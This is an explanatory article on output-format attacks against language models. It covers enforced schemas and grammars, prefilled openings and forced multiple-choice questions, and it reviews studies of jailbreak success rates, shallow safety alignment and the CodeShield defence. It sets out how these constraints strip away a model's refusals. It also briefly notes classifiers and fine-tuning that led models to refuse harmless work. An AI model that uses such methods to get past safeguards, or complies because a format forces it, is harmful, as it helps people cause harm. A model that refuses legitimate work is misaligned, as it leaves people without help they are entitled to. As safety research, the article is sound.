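# Output-format constraints as an attack on language models: forced structures, fixed openings and fabricated citations

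## What an output constraint is and how it reaches the model

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Its users often specify the form of the reply as well as its subject, and any such requirement on form is a format constraint. They may ask for a single word from a list, data that other software can read, a letter that opens in a set way, or a summary with five references. Most format constraints are harmless, and many are necessary. For example, a program that expects a date in a certain field will fail if it receives a paragraph instead.

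A required format can still change the content of an answer. A model may carry out a request it would otherwise have refused, or supply five references when only two exist. This can happen by accident, but when someone chooses the format to cause it, the format is a means of attack. Both cases depend on how a model produces text.

### Writing one token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the text, and has the model compute a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many steps:

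$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the answer tokens before it. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote those earlier tokens, so tokens that someone else inserted affect the continuation in the same way as tokens the model generated.

Models produce refusals by the same process. After a model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it further to refuse harmful requests. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, describe the aim of this training as placing nearly all of the model's probability on sentences such as "I cannot assist with that" whenever a request is harmful. In one common method, the developer pairs a refusal with a compliant answer to the same harmful request, and training shifts probability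 towards the refusal. The refusals in those pairs are usually ordinary prose, so the model learns to decline by writing certain sentences, which it can do only where the output format allows them.

### Three ways to impose a format

The simplest way to constrain a model's output is to put an instruction in the prompt, such as "answer yes or no". Anyone who can write to the model can do this, including a user in a chat window or a developer in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before each conversation. *Prompting best practices*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, advises developers to be specific about the output they want, show examples of it, and name the tags in which each part of the answer should go. The reasons for such constraints are ordinary: one of the guide's examples forbids ellipses because a speech engine will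 read the reply aloud and cannot pronounce them.

The model can disobey a stated constraint. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that instructions make well-formed output more likely but don't guarantee it. How often a model complies depends on the model. In August 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested its models on complicated schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of the fields and values an output must contain. An older model matched the schemas less than 40% of the time, while a newer one trained for the purpose matched them 93% of the time (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). Models have improved since. The remaining failures are a nuisance for developers, but they also provide some protection against attacks, because a model told to answer yes or no can still reply that the document does not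 settle the matter.

With a fixed opening, which developers call a prefill, somebody other than the model writes the first words of the answer, and the model continues from them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of older documentation, gives a harmless example in which the model is asked for its favourite colour. The developer begins the answer by saying that an AI has no favourite colour but would pick green if it had to, and stops at the word "because". The model then writes the reason. More practical uses include starting the answer with a curly brace, so that the model goes straight to the data without an introduction, and resuming an answer that broke off halfway. Anthropic's current guide also lists steering around unnecessary refusals among the technique's past uses.

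A fixed opening sets only the words it contains, and the model may go on to qualify them or take them back. How often it does so matters a good deal if safety training mainly protects the first words of a response, as some researchers hold. Anthropic stopped accepting fixed openings for the final answer with its Claude 4.6 models, and newer models return an error, though earlier ones still allow them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, can still fix the opening, because they control all the text that goes into the model. A chat user can usually only request a certain opening, which is a stated constraint that the model may ignore.

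The third way is to enforce the constraint through constrained decoding, in which the software that runs the model blocks, at every step, each token that would break the format. OpenAI illustrates this with a schema that has one numeric field called "value". The output has to begin with a curly brace. After the brace and the first letters of the field name, a second brace would make the output invalid, so the software blocks it. The set of permitted tokens changes after every token, so the software converts the schema into a grammar in advance and checks the output against it as the text grows.

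Developers use enforced constraints because one missing brace can stop a program. Typical jobs are turning an email into a customer record, querying a database of orders, or pulling tasks and due dates out of meeting notes. Developers send the schema with the request, and the provider's software applies it. Some providers also accept a complete grammar from the customer, and vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have the feature built in, as Zhang and colleagues note. People who ran open-weight models could enforce constraints before OpenAI's customers could. The programmer Simon Willison observed in 2024 that open-source tools could already restrict which token such models chose next. Someone typing into a finished application normally cannot set an enforced constraint unless the developer has exposed the setting.

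A single setting can determine whether a schema is enforced or only stated. Cerebras, a company that hosts models for developers, guarantees that the output fits the schema when the "strict" setting is on, and treats the schema as a hint when it is off. According to *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's current documentation on schema enforcement, a request with an enforced schema automatically gives the model an extra system prompt that explains the expected format. An experimenter who turns enforcement on may therefore also be changing the prompt, and either change could cause a difference in behaviour. According to the same documentation, enforcement applies only to the answer, not to any reasoning the model writes out first.

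### What enforcement does to the probabilities

Let $h$ be everything the model has in front of it at some step, the prompt and the answer so far, and let $A(h)$ be the set of tokens the format permits next. If $p(a \mid h)$ is the model's own probability for token $a$, constrained decoding replaces it with

$$q(a \mid h) = \frac{p(a \mid h)}{\alpha(h)} \ \text{ if } a \in A(h), \qquad q(a \mid h) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

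$$\text{where } \alpha(h) = \sum_{b \in A(h)} p(b \mid h).$$

Blocked tokens get probability zero, and dividing the remaining probabilities by $\alpha(h)$ makes them sum to one again. Reddy and colleagues use the term feasible mass for $\alpha(h)$, which is the share of the model's original probability that was on permitted tokens.

Suppose a model has read a contract and must say whether it allows early termination, and assume for simplicity that each possible answer is one token. The developer's schema permits only "yes" and "no", to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.07 and 0.03. The feasible mass is their sum, 0.10, so each probability is multiplied by ten when the two are rescaled to sum to 1.

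| Answer | Model's own probability | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| cannot tell | 0.90 | 0 |
| yes | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| no | 0.03 | 0.30 |

If the software always picks the most likely token, the reader gets a plain "yes" to which the model had given 7%. The constraint preserves the seven-to-three odds between "yes" and "no" but hides the fact that the model put little weight on either. A model that had judged the clause legible and given "yes" a probability of 0.70 from the start would produce the same output. The feasible mass would distinguish the two models, but it does not appear in the filled-in form. Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at a single step as $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is about 2.3 here. It would be about 0.1 if "cannot tell" had held only a tenth of the probability.

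Whether enforcing the constraint does harm depends on the right answer. Enforcement raised the chance of a correct answer from 0.07 to 0.70 if the contract allows early termination, but cut it from 0.90 to zero if the contract is silent on the matter. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, enforcing a constraint on the final answer cannot lower expected accuracy if the constraint permits the correct answer and the prompt, expected format and any prior reasoning stay the same. Arithmetic problems permit the correct answer because it is a number and the schema has a slot for one. The schema excludes the correct response when the document doesn't answer the question and "cannot tell" is not an option, or when the model ought to refuse and refusals are not an option.

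Real answers run to more than one token, which adds a further distortion, because the software rescales the probabilities at each step without accounting for how many valid answers each choice leaves open. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example in which a model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the format requires exactly one 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, and the model gives them equal probability, so each should come up a third of the time. Under constrained decoding, the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 1, only 100 remains possible, so that string comes up half the time and the other two a quarter each. In longer answers, then, a constraint can also change the relative odds of the permitted answers. In the contract case, some of the probability on the word "yes"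 may have belonged to "yes, but only after ninety days' notice", and a schema that ends the answer after one word assigns all of it to the unqualified "yes".

Forced tokens also become part of the text the model uses to choose later tokens. Reddy and colleagues give an example in which a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 inside a single field of JSON, a common data format. It wrote 27, the value of the bracket, which is only an intermediate step. When the model wrote an unconstrained draft before the schema was applied, it gave the correct answer, 14. Across their tests, drafting first recovered much of the lost accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters from 15% to 39%.

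Nguyen and colleagues attribute less of the apparent performance loss to blocking tokens. In tests of eleven open-weight models, they traced most of it to comparisons in which the prompt or the requested format had also changed. When those were matched, constrained decoding did as well as free decoding or better. The two results can be reconciled. A model that has to start with the answer field loses the chance to work the problem out first, but blocking a few invalid tokens after it has done so does little harm, as long as the remaining tokens allow a correct answer.

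### Attack or accident

The yes-or-no form for contracts might come from a developer who never considered that a contract might not cover early termination. It might equally come from somebody who removed the third choice to get a document stating that the contract can be ended early. The schema and the output are the same in both cases. The second is a format-based attack because its purpose is to get a prohibited or false output by controlling the form of the answer, whereas the first is a design mistake. Both harm a reader of the result equally, but the remedies differ, because a developer who made a mistake will welcome a correction and an attacker will undo it.

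OpenAI warns developers about the accidental kind in its current guide, *Structured Outputs*. The guide says that the model always tries to fit the schema and may invent content when the input is unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. OpenAI requires a value for every field, so a developer who wants to let the model leave one blank must explicitly permit the value "null". Null is then a decline option, a permitted output through which the model can refuse, abstain or report that it has no answer. Adding "cannot tell" to the contract form would provide another decline option and, in the example, restore the missing 0.90.

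OpenAI and Anthropic let their models refuse dangerous requests even when a schema is enforced. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field outside the schema, and Anthropic lets a refusal message take precedence over the schema. These exceptions are for safety refusals and don't apply when a model merely lacks the information it needs. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the software decides whether to allow any exception, and an attacker is unlikely to do so.

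A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model comply with a harmful request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides jailbreaks into those that rewrite the prompt and those that alter the system's configuration, including how it selects tokens. A content-based attack uses what the prompt says, such as a false pretext or a disguised request. A format-based attack can belong to either group, because its constraint can be stated in the prompt or enforced through the configuration. An enforced constraint may not look suspicious. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested was the ordinary grammar of a programming language, which a developer would use to make sure that code runs, and it left a model no way to refuse in prose.

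### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a judge finds that the model gave the prohibited output. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model with instructions to grade the response. For $n$ requests with responses $R_i$ to prompts $P_i$, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure,

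$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).$$

The number therefore depends on the judge as well as the model. Suppose a tester asks the model the yes-or-no question about 100 contracts, all silent on early termination, and the software samples tokens according to the probabilities in the table above. One judge counts any answer other than "cannot tell" as a success, and finds 100. Another counts only the false statement that the contract allows termination, and finds about 70. Without the constraint, the same judges would find about 10 and about 7. Both judges detect a large effect, but a reader who compared the first judge's result with the constraint in one study to the second's in another would see a difference of about 30 points between two identical models.

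Real differences can be wider. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports five attacks on a small open-weight model, each repeated with several language models as judge. Under the most basic judging method, one attack's success rate was 6% with a Qwen model as judge and 88% with a Gemma model. These were separate runs in which the judge also guided the attack, so the gap reflects both what each judge counted as success and what it led the attack to find. A more cautious judging method narrowed the range, but results still varied by 12 to 28 points depending on the judge model.

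Judges that look for refusal phrases are especially unreliable with format constraints, because an enforced schema can make those phrases impossible. The judge then records a success even when the fields contain only harmless filler. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. An attack that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies differ in whether they report a single try or the best of many. Rates are worth comparing when they come from the same study and use the same judge and number of tries. For a format-based attack, the most useful comparison is between the same requests with and without the constraint.

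### Retrieval-augmented generation

Citations are also part of an output's format, and many come from systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and places them in the prompt. The model then answers from those passages, usually with a label after each claim identifying the passage that supports it. Anthropic's prompting guide recommends wrapping each document in tags that include its source, such as a file name, and suggests asking the model to quote the relevant parts before it begins the task. Unless separate software adds the labels, the model writes them one token at a time like the rest of the answer, and an instruction to put one after every sentence is a stated constraint like any other.

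## The view that models comply because the format leaves no way to decline

Models learn to refuse harmful requests by writing certain sentences, and may learn little else about handling such requests. One explanation of format-based attacks is that a format that rules out those sentences removes the model's only safe response, so the model continues with whatever the format still permits. Zhang and colleagues argue this for models that write code. They say safety training relies almost entirely on natural language and fails when natural language is unavailable.

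In its strongest form, the view holds that an attacker doesn't need to persuade the model or disguise the request. A model may be strongly inclined to refuse and still comply, because no permitted output expresses a refusal. To fix this, developers would only have to restore the option to decline.

### The empty overlap

Let $R$ be the set of refusals a model has learned and $F$ the set of outputs a format permits. Zhang and colleagues' argument is that the two sets have no member in common:

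$$R \cap F = \emptyset \quad \Rightarrow \quad P_F(y \in R \mid x) = 0$$

Here $P_F$ is the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ when software enforces the format. The conclusion follows because constrained decoding gives no probability to anything outside $F$, and more refusal training cannot change that. A model that would refuse 99.9% of the time in free text will never refuse under such a format, just like one that would refuse half the time.

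This proves that the model will not refuse, but the model is certain to comply only if every output in $F$ is prohibited. Otherwise, compliance depends on how the model divides its probability between the harmless and prohibited outputs in $F$.

Suppose a quiz website tells its assistant not to reveal an answer before the closing date, and a player asks for it. In free text the assistant refuses 96% of the time, returns a blank 1% of the time and gives the answer away 3% of the time. The website then enforces a format that allows only a blank or an answer. The assistant can no longer refuse in words, so if each response counts as a single step, it returns a blank 25% of the time and gives the answer away 75% of the time. Training has made the assistant refuse reliably without teaching it to prefer a blank to the answer. If it had returned a blank 3.9% of the time in free text and given the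 answer away 0.1% of the time, it would have refused just as often, but under the format it would have given the answer away only 2.5% of the time.

Output formats rule out refusals less often than this view suggests. A field that accepts only a number, or one value from a list, leaves no room for a refusal. But a JSON field that accepts any text can hold "I can't help with that", and a computer program can include the same words in a comment. Zhang and colleagues write only that refusals are generally invalid under a code grammar. If a model that has learned to refuse in an opening sentence doesn't refuse inside a comment, the obstacle is its training rather than the format.

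### Forced choice between harmful options

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that offer no option to refuse. Annotators wrote 300 questions in Chinese, each asking how to do something harmful and listing four harmful answers. The questions covered five areas equally, including fraud, violence and invasion of privacy. Translators and native-speaker proofreaders then produced a matching English set.

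The researchers asked 14 models every question in seven formats. The first was the open question alone. The second added the options, the third labelled the item as multiple choice, and the fourth asked the model to choose. The fifth also asked for an explanation, the sixth for a concrete procedure, and the seventh for a better method if the model knew one.

They measured success in two ways. The ordinary attack success rate counts any response that gives harmful help, or that selects, prefers, ranks or justifies a harmful option with more than just its letter. The severe rate counts only responses that also contain workable steps or other information that makes the harm substantially easier to carry out. GPT-4o graded the responses for both rates. For the ordinary rate, it graded each response under three differently worded prompts, and three of the researchers settled any disagreement between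 the grades.

Between the first format and the fifth, the attack success rate in Chinese rose from 1.0% to 31.0% against GPT-4o and from 0% to 72.3% against DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 remained far more resistant, at 1.7% and 5.7%. (Anthropic has released several newer Sonnet models since Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025.) Averaged across models, the severe rate on the Chinese questions rose from 4.7% to 53.4%. The English questions produced a similar rise, from 5.0% to 51.7%, so the models were doing much more than naming an option. Language made little difference overall, though some models were considerably weaker in one of the two.

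Many models partly recovered when the format went on to demand a procedure. On the Chinese questions, Qwen3-Max's severe rate fell from 65.7% in the fifth format to 20.3% in the sixth and 12.7% in the seventh, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 78.0% to about 6%. The average severe rate in the seventh format was 31.6% in Chinese and 44.1% in English, still many times the rate for open questions. Some models hardly recovered, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rate stayed above 93% in English throughout.

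The attack succeeded more often on questions written by AI. Chen and colleagues had three models write 300 Chinese questions each. Claude Sonnet 4's rate in the fifth format was 99.7% on the questions from GPT-5, and GPT-5 reached 82.7% on its own questions. Chen and colleagues mention that, besides difficulty, these sets may differ from the human-written one in wording, directness and how close a question lies to the boundary of what is harmful. They use the sets only as a stress test.

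Finally, the researchers gave the English questions a fifth answer that let the model refuse. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Open question | Forced choice with explanation | Same, with decline option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7 | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
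| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3 | 70.0 | 64.7 |

For five of the six models, one additional line in the prompt undid most or all of the effect.

### Whether the missing option was the cause

Chen and colleagues stated the constraint only in the prompt, so every model could still have refused in its own words. The table therefore supports the view less strongly than it appears to. Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest example. When the decline option was available, it chose that option in only 2.0% of cases but refused in its own words, outside the list, in 33.3%.

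GPT-4o could also decline when the prompt offered no option to do so. With the multiple-choice prompt unchanged, a safety-oriented instruction in the system prompt lowered its rate from 34.3% to 1.3%, the same rate as with the decline option. The decline option may therefore have helped mainly by reminding the model that refusing was acceptable. Adding the option also gave the model a way to refuse, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

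The partial recovery also counts against the view. The sixth format gave a model no more opportunity to decline than the fifth, yet Llama-3.1-8B's rate in Chinese dropped by 72 points between them. Perhaps a demand for a concrete procedure resembles the requests that developers train models to refuse, while a quiz question with an explanation does not. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not examine the models' internals.

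Other tests point to the options themselves. GPT-4o's rate in Chinese fell from 31.0% to 8.7% when the researchers deleted the four answers but still asked for an answer with an explanation. In a separate test on four models, they kept the harmful question and the format but replaced the answers with harmless ones. The models still chose options, but the severe rate fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to 2.0% or less. Neither version offered a way to refuse, but the harmless answers let the models satisfy the format without doing harm.

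Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Góral and colleagues (2025), in which all the options were harmful but none achieved the goal in the question. Models tended to refuse these questions. A forced choice therefore seems to be most effective when the harmful answers are plausible.

With the AI-written questions, listing the options was often enough for the attack to succeed. On GPT-5's questions, the attack's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 5.3% with the open question alone to 91.3% with four answers listed below it, even though the prompt neither asked for a choice nor restricted the reply. Part of the increase may come from how the judge counted successes. A model can answer a borderline open question harmlessly, but once four harmful options are listed, a reply that favours any of them counts as a success if it contains more than a bare letter.

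The seven formats also differed in the strength of their instructions. Each successive prompt required more, so a rising rate could reflect a narrower choice of answers, a firmer demand or a longer reply. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not isolate a single cause. The scoring also complicates the comparison, because a bare letter doesn't count as a success, and a model that has to explain its answer can't reply with only a letter. This may account for part of the rise in Llama-3.1-8B's English rate from 9.0% in the fourth format to 70.0% in the fifth.

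The researchers checked GPT-4o for such an effect by removing the request for an explanation from the fifth format. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, falling from 31.0% to 30.0%. This is odd because the shortened prompt asked for the option alone, which should have produced many answers that did not count. GPT-4o may have repeated the option's text or added remarks of its own.

A small training experiment supports a more modest version of the view. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions with refusals as the correct response. They mixed in 210 harmless questions in the same format, because a first attempt without them had taught the model to refuse harmless questions too. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65.0% to zero, even though the format still had no option to decline. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions.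 It had evidently been able to refuse all along but had not learned to do so in this format.

### Enforced code and the CodeShield defence

A model can refuse in prose unless the output format is enforced. Zhang and colleagues found that enforcing code-only output raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of more than 30 percentage points across ten models.

Even so, removing refusals did not make the models comply every time. Zhang and colleagues report averages over two sets of malicious requests for three open-weight models. By a rough calculation from these averages, of the requests that had not led to harmful output in free text, a net 76% did so under the constraint for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 44% for Qwen2.5-7B and 27% for LLaMA3-8B. If removing refusals were enough, all three figures would be close to 100%. On a stricter measure, whether the code did what the request asked,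 LLaMA3-8B scored slightly lower with the constraint (32.9%) than without it (35.2%).

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often responded to the constraint with a placeholder statement that does nothing when the program runs. The format therefore still allowed a safe response, contrary to the strongest form of the view. But when the researchers also ruled out that one statement, the attack's success rate against GPT-5 on one test set rose from 55% to 70%.

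CodeShield, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives a model many harmless things to write when it cannot refuse. It trains the model on an order of preference among three kinds of response to a malicious request:

$$\text{refusal in prose} \;\succ\; \text{harmless code} \;\succ\; \text{harmful code}$$

The model needs no signal that its output is constrained. In free text, the refusal is available and ranks highest. If the software blocks prose, the refusal is no longer available, and harmless code ranks highest among the remaining outputs. The equivalent in the quiz example is raising the share of blanks from 1% to 3.9% by reducing the answer's share.

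The researchers began with 744 malicious coding requests from an existing safety dataset and used another model to expand them to 2,000. For each request, they collected a prose refusal, a harmful program that the target model had written under the constraint, and five snippets drawn at random from a large public collection of code. The snippets are unrelated to the request, so they cannot fulfil it. Each snippet appeared in two training pairs, as the worse response when paired with the refusal and as the better response when paired with the harmful program. This produced ten pairs per request and 20,000 in all.

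The training method is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model so that it favours the better response in each pair. For a request $x$ with better response $y^+$ and worse response $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over all pairs. $P_\theta$ is the model in training and $P_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original, so $s$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences count. The loss shrinks as the better response gains on the worse one. Ordinary refusal training uses the same formula, but its pairs contain only refusals and harmful responses, so nothing in them directly teaches the model to prefer harmless code to harmful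 code.

The snippets vary because if a model always wrote the same placeholder or apologetic comment, an attacker could remove its safe response by excluding that construct. Random snippets use loops, functions, conditions and most other parts of a program. An attacker who excluded all of those would also exclude what a malicious program needs.

The next table compares the original models with versions trained on refusals alone and with CodeShield. The first two columns of figures are average attack success rates, and the last is the share of ordinary programming problems the model solved on the first attempt. All figures are percentages.

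| Model and training | Free text | Enforced code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, original | 28.4 | 83.1 | 68.6 |
| with refusals only | 5.4 | 77.4 | 65.4 |
| with CodeShield | 2.1 | 5.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 71.9 | 84.3 | 49.3 |
| with refusals only | 34.3 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| with CodeShield | 22.6 | 5.6 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, original | 54.5 | 66.7 | 53.7 |
| with refusals only | 9.5 | 46.6 | 45.2 |
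| with CodeShield | 4.8 | 7.9 | 46.9 |

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B match the view closely. Training on refusals made the model much safer in free text but changed little under enforced code, while training it to prefer harmless code to harmful code solved most of the problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on refusals is largely ineffective once the constraint applies. This conclusion is too strong for the other two models, whose rates of harmful output under enforced code fell by 39 and 20 points after the same training. Learning to refuse in prose made them less likely to write harmful code even where they could not refuse, so safety training can carry over somewhat from one form of output to another.

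The researchers also tested CodeShield against an attacker who knows about it. For up to ten rounds, another AI model read the response and tightened the grammar to exclude the harmless code it had seen. Success rates ranged from 4% to 13%, up by about five points in the worst case. The test counted only the final response, so an attacker who kept the best response from any round might do better.

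The effect on ordinary programming ability varied by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost less than two points and Qwen2.5-7B gained about two, probably because the training also included 40,000 ordinary coding tasks. LLaMA3-8B lost almost seven points, but it lost more when trained on refusals alone, so the harmless snippets do not seem to be responsible. These tests used standard programming exercises, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle legitimate requests that merely look suspicious, such as those of a security tester. The tester would receive unrelated code with no explanation, which is arguably worse than an open refusal. Only the model's developer can apply CodeShield, because it changes the model itself.

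### How providers return refusals under a schema

A company that runs its own models can instead let refusals bypass the schema. OpenAI has given refusals their own field since it launched enforced schemas in 2024, so a developer's program can check that field first and read the data only if there was no refusal. In streamed responses, the text of a refusal arrives as its own type of event.

Anthropic lets a refusal break the schema and marks the response with the stop reason "refusal". The response still carries the standard HTTP code for success, so a program that checks only for errors could mistake the refusal for data.

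Some of these refusals do not require the model to write anything. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, many current Claude models include safety classifiers, which can decline a request before any output appears or partway through. The response may then contain no text, only the stop reason and, in most cases, a category and a short explanation. A schema cannot rule out such a refusal, because the refusal is not part of the model's text. If a classifier stops a response partway, the developer should discard the partial output. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in fields such as cybersecurity can also trigger the classifiers, and it lets developers send a declined request to another model automatically. A schema field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may itself cause a refusal.

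A separate route for refusals helps only if the model or a classifier uses it. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's own service and still recorded more harmful output with the constraint than without it. But they enforced a programming language's grammar rather than a JSON schema, so their result doesn't show how well the refusal field works in its intended setting.

To handle missing information, the developer has to provide a decline option in the schema, usually field by field. On Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several companies, developers can allow a required field to be null, and AWS states that the model returns null for any field it cannot fill. A schema can have at most 16 nullable fields. Safety interventions appear elsewhere in the response. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists separate stop reasons for filtered content and for when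 a guardrail, a safety check the customer sets up, intervenes.

Google's *Structured outputs* guide for its Gemini models includes an example recipe schema with an optional field for preparation time. The text about chocolate chip cookies gives a baking time but no preparation time, and the sample response leaves the field out. Another example lets the model choose between two sets of fields, one for spam and one for legitimate messages. A developer could similarly add a third set for refusals, with a field for the reason, since a null value alone does not show whether the information was missing or the model was unwilling to give it.

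## The view that safety training protects mainly the start of a response

When an attacker writes the first words of an answer, models that would normally refuse often carry on, even though they could still refuse in the next sentence. The lack of a way to decline therefore doesn't easily explain why fixed openings work. A second explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. On this view, a model given an agreeable opening is already past the point where it would have refused, and it continues much as a model without safety training would.

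Researchers call this shallow alignment, a term from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). The paper first appeared in June 2024 and covers small Llama-2 and Gemma models that are now several generations old. Attacks that exploited the weakness already existed, and Qi and colleagues offered one explanation for several of them. They don't claim it covers every vulnerability.

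### Comparing trained and untrained models

Developers of open-weight models often publish both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version with safety training. Qi and colleagues gave such pairs 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

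The researchers then made the base models start their answers with openings of this kind. Without a fixed opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. This fell to 16.4% when the answer had to start with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with a slightly longer apology. For the Gemma base model, the figures were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. Even a model without safety training has learned from text how a sentence that starts as a refusal usually continues. Safety training could therefore make a model appear safe just by making those first words likely.

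To find out whether it had done so, the researchers took harmful answers from a GPT-3.5 model with its safeguards broken and ran them through both versions of each model. At every position, they compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

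The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero if the two versions agree completely. In a simple case, only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that continues the answer. If training raises the probability of refusing from 0.10 to 0.98, the divergence is about 2.2. If training raises it only from 0.10 to 0.12, the divergence is about 0.002.

In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this shows where training changed the model, but not whether each change made it safer. They tested behaviour more directly by starting the trained models' responses with the first few tokens of the harmful answers and letting the models continue. As they supplied more of these tokens, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

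Another experiment protected the early tokens during further training. Training Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five response tokens close to their original values, and constrained later tokens only weakly, the rate rose to only 4.6%. This is strong evidence that most of the model's ordinary safety was in those first few tokens.

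### The arithmetic of recovery

Let $s$ be the probability that a model refuses at the start, and $r$ the probability that it recovers, meaning that it stops and refuses after it has begun to comply. Then

$$P(\text{complies when free}) = (1-s)(1-r), \qquad P(\text{complies after a fixed opening}) = 1-r.$$

In the earlier example, an assistant must not reveal a quiz answer before the closing date. When it writes its own opening, it refuses at the start 98% of the time. In the remaining cases it stops before revealing the answer 10% of the time, so overall it gives the answer away 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of the time. If a player can fix an opening that promises the answer, the assistant can no longer refuse at the start, and it gives the answer away 90% of the time.

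More training of the usual kind might raise $s$ to 0.999. The assistant would then leak the answer 0.09% of the time in ordinary use, a twentyfold improvement, but still 90% of the time after a fixed opening. Raising $r$ to 0.95 instead would bring the rates to 0.1% in ordinary use and 5% after a fixed opening.

Ordinary safety tests measure only how often an assistant both fails to refuse at the start and fails to recover later. An assistant that refused at the start 80% of the time and recovered in 91% of the remaining cases would leak the answer in 1.8% of conversations without a fixed opening, the same rate as one that refused 98% of the time and recovered in 10% of the remaining cases. After a fixed opening, the first would leak the answer in 9% of cases and the second in 90%.

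The formula assumes that a model recovers equally often whoever wrote the beginning of the response and however long that beginning is. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the trained Llama-2 produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases after five fixed tokens and 57.0% after forty, which implies recovery rates of about 58% and 43%. Its training therefore still had an effect at later positions, but a weaker one.

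Newer models have the same weakness. In a February 2026 study for the research institute FAR.AI, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested 50 open-weight models and obtained harmful answers from all of them. When they counted the best of many attempts, they often succeeded on more than 95% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer.

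### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the examples that models learn from. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start to help with something harmful and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for its own answers, has a similar gap. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can't penalise what would follow one.

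Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, look instead at the training process. They argue that gradients, which determine how far and in which direction training adjusts each of the model's parameters, are strongest for early tokens, for two reasons. Early tokens depend on less preceding text, so their signal is less diluted. They also influence every later prediction, so training adjusts the parameters behind them based on the whole answer, while a late token contributes only its own signal. Safety training therefore changes the beginning of a response most and leaves later positions closer to the base model.

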